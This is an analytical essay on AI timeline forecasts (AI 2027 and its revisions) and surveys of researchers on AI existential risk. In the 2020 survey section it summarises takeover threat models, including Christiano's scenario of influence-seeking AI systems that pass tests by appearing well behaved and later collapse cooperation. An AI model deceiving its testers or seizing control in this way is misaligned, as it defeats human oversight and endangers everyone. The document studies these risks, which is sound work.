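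Lifland published a longer reply in December, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). He used the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades, when powerful AI may arrive soon. Ignoring that possibility or avoiding all long commitments would each assume something about when it will arrive. People therefore rely on some estimate whether or not they write it down, and he thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone. He also defended the faster curve with an argument that the original forecast had raised only with reservations. An AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition, and the horizon can become infinite in a finite time only if its doubling time shrinks.

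According to the same reply, the team fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with a few it had found itself. These fixes moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on the decision being made. A government deciding whether to prepare for very capable AI in 2027 would have good reason to do so at either figure. A student thinking of dropping out might reasonably do so at 55% but not at 30%. titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and Lifland mostly agreed but pointed out that choosing them requires a rough idea of how likely the possibilities are. Neither side had a model that had successfully predicted later events, so the dispute was partly about how confidently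 people should present forecasts from unproven models.

### FutureSearch's slower forecast

The forecasters had disagreed somewhat from the start. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to the timelines work and used the team's second method, but its median was 2032 from the model and 2033 after allowing for factors outside it. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* goes through the obstacles one at a time. FutureSearch roughly accepted the date for RE-Bench, but it expected AI to need 11 months to handle very large codebases, where the other forecasters expected three, and 13.5 months to become cheap and fast enough, where they expected 6.5. It also allowed ten more months for unforeseen problems.

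The biggest difference, 14 months, was over work without quick feedback. Developers train AI on tasks that a program can check, such as code with tests attached. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, researchers may need about as long to find out whether the AI's attempt was any good, which limits how fast they can train it. The four differences add up to 39 months. Breaking the disagreement down by obstacle is more useful than comparing two dates, because evidence on any one obstacle can show whose estimate was closer.

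FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) revisited the forecast a year later and found "an unnerving number of parallels" with the story. In the scenario, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a by-product of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had developed hacking skills in the same way, and it gave only roughly 40 organisations access. In the scenario, the American government also threatens to use emergency production powers and pushes out people who sympathise with AI safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use those powers against Anthropic. When the company refused to drop certain restrictions, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, but a judge blocked the label.

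FutureSearch admitted that it couldn't measure how many of the story's details were right, and a list of parallels will leave out most of the misses. Some matches are also loose, since the story is about individuals losing their jobs and the real dispute was about a company losing government work. FutureSearch did note that China, which is central to the plot, had played little visible part in the year's events. It moved its forecast only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

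### Grading the first year

The authors included many numbers in the scenario so that they could grade it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

The results behind that figure vary widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's coding time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as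 in the faulty graph the team had shared.

The average also depends on the method. The authors averaged first within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where progress mostly matched the predicted schedule, so the second method lets one well-predicted topic dominate. The authors' choice seems right, and it also made their forecast look less accurate.

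They then used the 65% to move the story's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, a year that begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the speed, those intervals become:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

Counting from April 2025 gives December 2027 to July 2029, which the authors give as "late-2027 to mid-2029". The same calculation gives May 2027 to July 2028 at 84%, and April 2028 to January 2030 at 58%. The choice of average alone can move the estimated arrival of superintelligence by up to a year and a half. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

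This calculation assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is where reality lagged most. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that by the authors' own scoring the research speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% figure came largely from benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but only indirect evidence that it is accelerating research.

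### Later, then earlier

The authors had already replaced their models by the time of the grading. The December update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. The authors' personal forecasts moved less because they had always adjusted the old models' output.

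The new milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first row of the table uses slightly different milestones: general human-level AI for Kokotajlo and the superhuman coder for Lifland.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Original forecast |
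| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model, slower early speedup |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New evidence from coding speedups and revenue |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the turn in April. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, mainly because measurements of new models showed METR's trend continuing at its faster rate. Over ten doublings, this shortens the forecast by 15 months. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months.

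In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method that did not depend on time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made coding at AI companies twice as fast as normal, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He set the threshold for an automated coder at 20 times normal speed. To reach it, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The authors were surprised that methods based on coding speed, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. They now thought reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

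### METR's report and the November forecast

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that progress was about twice its historical rate, though it could have been anywhere from 1.3 to three times that rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

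Five days later the AI Futures team turned this into a forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February it had been well behind. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they meant an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

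In the August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. To make a new prediction, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. But so few simulations could have matched that the ones they kept were unusual, and they could not say with confidence which of the model's assumptions had been wrong. They also relied on simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

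A measurement this far from a model's prediction may be wrong. At the bottom of METR's range, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low estimate would have surprised him much less. Outsiders also can't check the main evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, and critics question how independent METR can be when it needs the company's permission to investigate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to say by how much.

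Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than either the original scenario or an extension of METR's chart would imply. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which must have answers that a program can mark. METR's estimate also rests on well-specified tests, so both results could be accurate if AI is improving quickly on such tests and more slowly on the rest of the work, which it must also do for the 2027 forecast to hold.

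Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress and changed his view only slightly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the default.

### How much the swings matter

In 19 months, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later by well over a year and then earlier by more than two years. A forecaster who uses evidence well will often revise a forecast, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If the dates had moved back a year every year, readers could have expected the next delay and discounted the forecast. The team's dates moved in both directions, which is a good sign, though one reversal doesn't prove much.

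The swings are large because the calculation involves repeated doubling. A difference of a month or two in the doubling time, which is hard to detect in a dozen noisy data points, grows to a year or more by the end. Mistakes in the model add to the swings. Correcting the original model moved Lifland's median by 27 months, a larger shift than a year of real progress in AI had made to his personal forecast by April 2026. A single median from this kind of model could be off by more than a year or two.

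The forecast ranges held up better than the single-year estimates. In April 2025, Lifland gave an 80% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive between 2026 and some time after 2050, and every median he has published since falls within that range. But the range spans more than 24 years, so almost any outcome would fit it, and most readers remembered 2027 because it was in the title.

The 4% miss also deserves some weight because it concerned the speed of AI research, which determines all the later dates. A miss on just any quantity would mean little, since a team that tracks a dozen unrelated quantities has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one 4% surprise. METR's work drove the revisions in both April and November, so the second revision does not independently confirm the first.

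### Predicting a future and recommending one

Shortly before the August update, the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing a course that they want governments to take. *AI 2027*, by contrast, aimed for accuracy and stated that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation." In November, Lifland and colleagues pointed to *Plan A* as the international agreement that should follow an industry-wide pause.

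Assessing a plan means asking whether each step is feasible, whether the countries involved would have reasons to comply, and what would happen if one of them cheated. The method of the February grading can't be applied, because a plan's dates are not predictions and, if governments ignore the plan, events will not show whether it would have worked. Writing the plan as a story can expose gaps, as it does with vignettes, but it can also make the plan look more achievable than it is, since the author decides how every government responds.

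Publishing both kinds of scenario creates two further problems. The first is that a team that wants a pause might be tempted to forecast early dates. There is little evidence of this, since the team moved its dates later throughout 2025, even though doing so weakened its case for urgency. The second, which is harder to avoid, is that the forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies pause in 2027, the prediction for that year will go untested, much as RAND's forecast of war would have if governments had taken its panel's advice.

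Readers can check some of the intermediate figures before then. If AI companies were coding at twice the normal speed in August 2026 and the gain doubles every five months, they should reach three times the normal speed in January 2027 and five times in June.

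## The 2020 survey on which catastrophe scenarios are likeliest

*AI 2027* describes one route to catastrophe in detail, but a single story can't show how likely that route is compared with others. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked AI safety and governance researchers how likely they thought different routes were. In August 2020 they invited 135 people, some independent and the rest from organisations such as AI Impacts, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 75 responded (56%).

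Respondents had to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that it happened through each of five scenarios or in some other way. Their answers are conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't indicate how likely one is. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% could give the same answers as someone who puts it at 90%.

### The five scenarios

The organisers named the first scenario "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. In it, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little that people value. They later thought the name was probably a mistake, since the book describes many other scenarios.

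The next two scenarios come from *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought that catastrophe probably would not be a sudden coup by one machine. Part 1 starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can test which methods reduce reported crime much more easily than which ones prevent crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search a vast number of strategies. In Christiano's story, law enforcement eventually keeps complaints down by hiding its failures, and companies profit by manipulating customers. People correct the measures for a while, but the work becomes too complex for them, and the automated systems that take it over also pursue measurable targets. Society gets richer for some time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

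Part 2 concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whichever systems score well, and a system seeking influence would try to score well to get it. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such systems, because the ones that pass could be the best at appearing well behaved. They stay useful until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. At that point they no longer gain by cooperating, and a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off the collapse. Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems like this. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to fake them.

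In the survey's fourth scenario, a war between humans becomes an existential catastrophe only because of developments in AI. The fifth scenario is misuse, in which one or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by deliberately using AI outside such a war.

### Even averages, uneven answers

In the unpublished full results, the average shares were 16% for "Superintelligence", 18% for Part 1, 16% for Part 2, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for "other". The published summary gives slightly different averages, between 15% and 18% for each of the five named scenarios, so war and misuse would add up to at least 30%. The figures may differ because the organisers told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each average can cover a different group of people.

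The medians were lower, at 10–12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". They add up to less than 100% because the medians of separate answers need not add up to the median of their total. For the same reason, the median total for the three scenarios in which AI systems take control was 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages do not show. Almost all of them (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and the average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points. That distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Respondents were also unsure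 of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about the odds on a fair die).

The list of options may have shaped the averages. Fox and Clemen showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people who divide probability among listed options tend to start from equal shares and then adjust too little. An equal split among six options gives each about 17%, close to the averages for the named scenarios. It also gives the three AI takeover scenarios a total of 50%, the same as the median respondent's total. If the organisers had merged those three into one option, an equal split would have given takeover 25%.

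This bias can't be the whole explanation, because only 4% of respondents gave every scenario more than 10%. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related work, supported the effect but found it depended more on context than expected. Still, the 50% is weak evidence that researchers considered takeover as likely as everything else combined. A second survey with the options grouped differently would have shown how much of the 50% came from the grouping.

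### From a share to a risk

To turn a conditional share into a probability, one multiplies it by the total risk. If the total risk is 10% and a scenario's share is 25%, the risk from that scenario is:

0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 2.5%

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which drew on the unpublished paper, the respondents' median estimate of the total risk was about 10%, and individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

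Because the answers vary so widely, multiplying the group's average total by its average share can mislead, as can multiplying two medians. Multiplying each person's total by their share and then averaging the results is safer.

Adding up the risks from several scenarios works only if no catastrophe is counted twice. The organisers excluded some overlaps, for example by leaving AI-related wars out of misuse. But Christiano had named a conflict between states as a likely trigger for Part 2, so a respondent could reasonably count such a catastrophe under both Part 2 and war. Suppose each scenario covers 30% of catastrophes, including 10% that involve both. Together they cover 50%, not 60%. If the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, they account for 5 percentage points of it, not 6.

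Another design avoids double counting by asking for a single main cause. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models to estimate the total risk and then choose the most important driver from a list that included competitive races and accidents within organisations. A drawback is that a catastrophe with two equally necessary causes counts under only one of them. The models' agreement with the 2020 median is not independent support for it, since language models learn from text in which people discuss such estimates.

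### What respondents may have misunderstood

Several respondents told the organisers that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Clarke later agreed. He and his colleagues had tested the questions in about ten calls, each with a volunteer who thought aloud while completing the survey. One tester would ask them to make the scenarios exclusive, and the next would ask them to undo the change. Clarke worried more that respondents had interpreted the same description differently without anyone noticing, in which case the averages would combine answers to different questions.

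Readers had already disagreed about what Christiano's essay meant. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that its wording misled people into thinking no robot armies would seize control, citing a news article as an example. A respondent with that impression might have given Part 2 a lower share than one who imagined a military takeover.

The "other" category has a similar problem, because some respondents used it for scenarios that were explicitly variations on "Superintelligence" or one of Christiano's two. The 25% for "other" therefore overstates how much of the risk lay outside the list, though nobody has published an estimate of by how much. Wei Dai, another early commenter on Christiano's essay, suggested two scenarios that were better candidates for "other". AI-driven propaganda could leave everyone effectively insane, or people could use AI to build separate utopias that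 turned out to be terrible. Wei Dai also warned that one vivid story could stick in readers' minds as the only danger. Christiano replied that some of these were separate problems from the one he was describing, the failure to build AI that tries to do what its operators want.

A more basic objection was that the survey defined the catastrophe too broadly. The survey counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe, advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. One critic complained that the question merged the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, which call for opposite responses.

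The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases, since different decisions about AI could have prevented both kinds of catastrophe, but that they should have made this clear. They added that they were asking what might go wrong, not what to do about it. Schuett called the criticism "justified" but guessed that few respondents had thought of these cases. At least one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. This ambiguity probably matters most for the war scenario, because anyone who included wars that AI could have prevented had reason to give it a larger share.

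### How little the scenarios had been examined

Clarke and colleagues concluded that researchers should study the neglected scenarios more closely and look for new ones. "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others, but respondents did not assign it a larger share of the probability. Almost all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had no public write-up. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" had the highest average probability of the named scenarios, yet its main source was half of a blog post. Clarke had found that half more confusing than Part 2, so he spent about 70 hours trying to work out what it meant (Clarke 2020, *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*).

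This conclusion is more reliable than the percentages because it requires only that informed people take the neglected scenarios seriously, which would still be true if every share were off by several points. The one weakness the organisers admitted was that more analysis might not help much if researchers still disagreed after earlier attempts to settle the matter, though they thought there had been too few attempts to tell.

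A commenter, Maxime Riche, matched each scenario to a field of research and used the survey results to calculate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest version of the problem of misaligned AI. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riche answered that uncertain estimates are still worth using when nobody has better ones. That is fair, but his result also depends on which field he assigned to each scenario, and the survey had not asked about that.

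### Surveying people who chose the work

Every respondent had chosen a career in AI safety or governance, in most cases presumably because they already considered the risk serious. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes a similar effect in forecasts of AI progress, where people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers. The effect can be large even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 900 people put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field will have 9 people from the first group and 20 from the second. Its median estimate will be 30%, compared with 1% for all 1,000 people.

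People also learn from their work, so concern may result from expertise as well as motivate people to acquire it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Both explanations predict that pattern, and a single survey can't separate them, but a study that followed people from before they entered the field would.

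In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a sister survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They gave a median of 20% for existential catastrophe from too little technical safety research, and 30% for catastrophe from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised the survey in his newsletter, *How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* (2021), where he warned about selection effects and told readers not to quote such numbers as what "experts predict".

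Conditional shares avoid part of this problem, because the question sets aside disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen. But people also choose a specialism within the field. Astral Codex Ten reports that respondents in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to scenarios in which AI pursues the wrong goals. Judging by eye from the graphs, the difference was roughly 10% against 15%, so inviting more people from one group would have moved the overall averages by a few points.

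Surveying a different profession changes the selection bias but doesn't remove it. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, more than half of respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. This suggests worry extends beyond AI safety organisations, but 93% of the sample had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

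A larger group of experts also disagreed over scenarios. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have averaged 12.5%, so they shared some priorities but had no dominant one. The question covered any harm within five years, so the percentages don't show how much each risk contributes to existential risk.

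### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees of the small, invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risks. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%.

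The increase from 10% in 2020 to 25% in the summit survey may reflect a real rise in concern, but the two surveys covered different people and worded the question differently, so we can't tell from these data. The summit question did not mention AI as the cause, and one respondent attributed most of their estimate to dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about the meaning of "disempowerment", and some did not count a future in which humans lose control but human values survive.

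The summit survey asked whether the community working on existential risk should put more or less of its resources into each danger, on a scale from −2 to +2, rather than asking for conditional shares. Respondents most supported work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for instance to make an authoritarian state permanent. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents may still have considered it likely, since someone can think a danger is the largest and also believe that it already receives enough of the available money and staff.

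Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to the risk of misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, given them memos that promoted work on human takeover, and then polled them. The organisers accepted that the memos had some influence, but replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter named five schools of thought that the guest list might have missed, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine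 learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about half of these were decently represented.

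## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers (2016 to 2024)

People who work on AI risk are a small and unusual part of the AI field. To learn what the rest of the field thinks, AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It kept the questions almost identical so readers can compare answers across surveys.

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was the largest. The team invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of these, 2,778 took part, which AI Impacts counts as a 15% response rate. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents.

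The organisers tried to attract people with all kinds of views. Their invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They also sent many reminders and paid participants $50. To keep the survey short, they showed most questions to only a random 5–50% of respondents. They wrote several versions of some important questions and gave each version to a different random group. Because the groups were random, a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

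### One event, two dates

Most respondents to the 2023 survey forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

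A smaller random group of 774 people forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2164.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the survey's forecast for it is 69 years later. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The gap is therefore mostly a framing effect, in which different wording produced different answers to nearly the same question.

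Grace and colleagues do not know which difference in wording was responsible. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would replace their staff.

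The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the original method gives full automation a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI a chance of more than 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe there was at least a 60% chance of something derailing science by mid-century. Question order and confusion about adoption are more plausible causes.

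The forecasts also depended on how the survey asked for them. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but the second group's median probability was only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

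These framing effects are larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the change is more trustworthy than the dates themselves because the wording stayed the same, so any bias it caused should mostly cancel out. Even in the format that produces later dates, respondents in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

But forecasts for individual tasks hardly moved. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, and the average change was one year. The HLMI forecast moved far more, perhaps because the tasks that researchers expected to take longest were not on the list. It may also partly reflect the excitement of the year after ChatGPT's release.

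### How to combine forecasts that disagree

Each respondent gives only three points, for example a 10% chance in five years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. To turn these into a forecast for every year, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers. It then averages the curves' probabilities for each year.

Adamczewski found problems with the curve fitting. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 5,000 to 1. More than 15% of the curves fitted extremely badly. Yet when he replaced the gamma curves with curves that passed through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original curves were acceptable.

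The choice between mean and median has a much larger effect. Asked about full automation by 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others near 100%. Suppose five people answer 0%, 0%, 5%, 95% and 100%. Their mean is 40% and their median is 5%. If the person in the middle changes 5% to 95%, the mean rises to 58% and the median to 95%. The mean is steadier, but a minority who think the event almost impossible can keep it from getting high for centuries. By the original method, full automation does not reach an 80% chance until 2843.

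Adamczewski used the median, although he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. He also pooled the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions with equal weight, since he considered them two versions of the same question. This gave a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date combines answers from people who were asked different questions, so it is not really any group's forecast.

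He pooled the forecasts because he thought people tended to quote whichever date suited them. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the much later date for full automation. He would prefer readers to remember a range of years and how much the experts disagreed. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

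### What the researchers said about extinction

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, each answering one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for AI advances causing such an outcome at any time, 5% for their causing it within 100 years, and 10% for an outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

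The 10% answer is too high relative to the first answer of 5%, because every catastrophe that results from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman described.

The median alone also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. For the general version, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gives a mean of 16.2% and reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

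In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out that researchers disagreed and that the survey question included outcomes people would survive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey itself.

Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, replied to the main criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Some criticisms came from misunderstandings. Only about a quarter of respondents saw the question about the next 100 years, so critics thought most had skipped the subject, but at least 95% had answered some version of it. Other critics suspected that the organisers wanted to please their funders. Grace answered that money for this work was easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

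She largely accepted a more basic objection, that AI researchers have no reliable way to predict such events. She thought the answers were still useful because they disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. Some respondents who wrote "5%" may have meant a much smaller chance, and the answers might have been lower if the survey had asked for one-in-X odds.

### The 85% who did not reply

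Non-response is a more serious problem. If the researchers who replied were more worried than those who ignored the invitation, the survey overstates the field's concern. This bias could be large even though the 15% response rate is not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a rate of about 10% for an invitation list of this size, and a similar survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%.

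A worst-case calculation shows how badly. Suppose half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and let q be the share of non-respondents who would have done the same. The share among everyone invited is then:

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × q

The share would be 7.5% if every non-respondent would have answered below 5%, and 92.5% if they would all have answered 5% or more. The range is 85 points wide because 85% of the answers are missing, so inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it unless a higher proportion of them replied. Neither extreme is believable, but any narrower range requires an assumption about the people who did not answer.

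Part of Grace's reply is that about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers when they saw the questions about extinction. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, the median answer would still be 5%. She argues that if the subject had put many people off in advance, it would also have made many quit partway through. That is reasonable, though people who had started stood to gain $50 by finishing.

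The vague invitation is better evidence about the people who never started the survey than about those who looked at the questions and left. Around 15% of those who looked left without answering any, roughly 490 people or 2–3% of those invited. Extinction first appeared on the third page, and many of them had probably left by then. Some recipients of the invitation would have recognised the organisers or followed the links to earlier surveys. Grace guesses, from what she calls a tiny informal poll, that something like 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts it is that many.

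Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest. Worried specialists therefore did not produce the headline figure. This doesn't show that non-respondents would have given the same answer, since people who have barely considered a question may choose 5% because it is a familiar way of saying "unlikely".

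These findings allow a more realistic calculation. If 10% of non-respondents avoid the survey because they consider the risk negligible, and the rest resemble the respondents who had thought little about it, then q is 45%, and about 46% of everyone invited would give 5% or more. If 30% avoid it for that reason, the overall figure is about 37%. So it is hard to believe that fewer than a third of these researchers would give 5% or more, but the true median could easily be somewhat below 5%. Both results assume that the remaining non-respondents resemble respondents who had thought little about the risk, which respondents' answers can't confirm.

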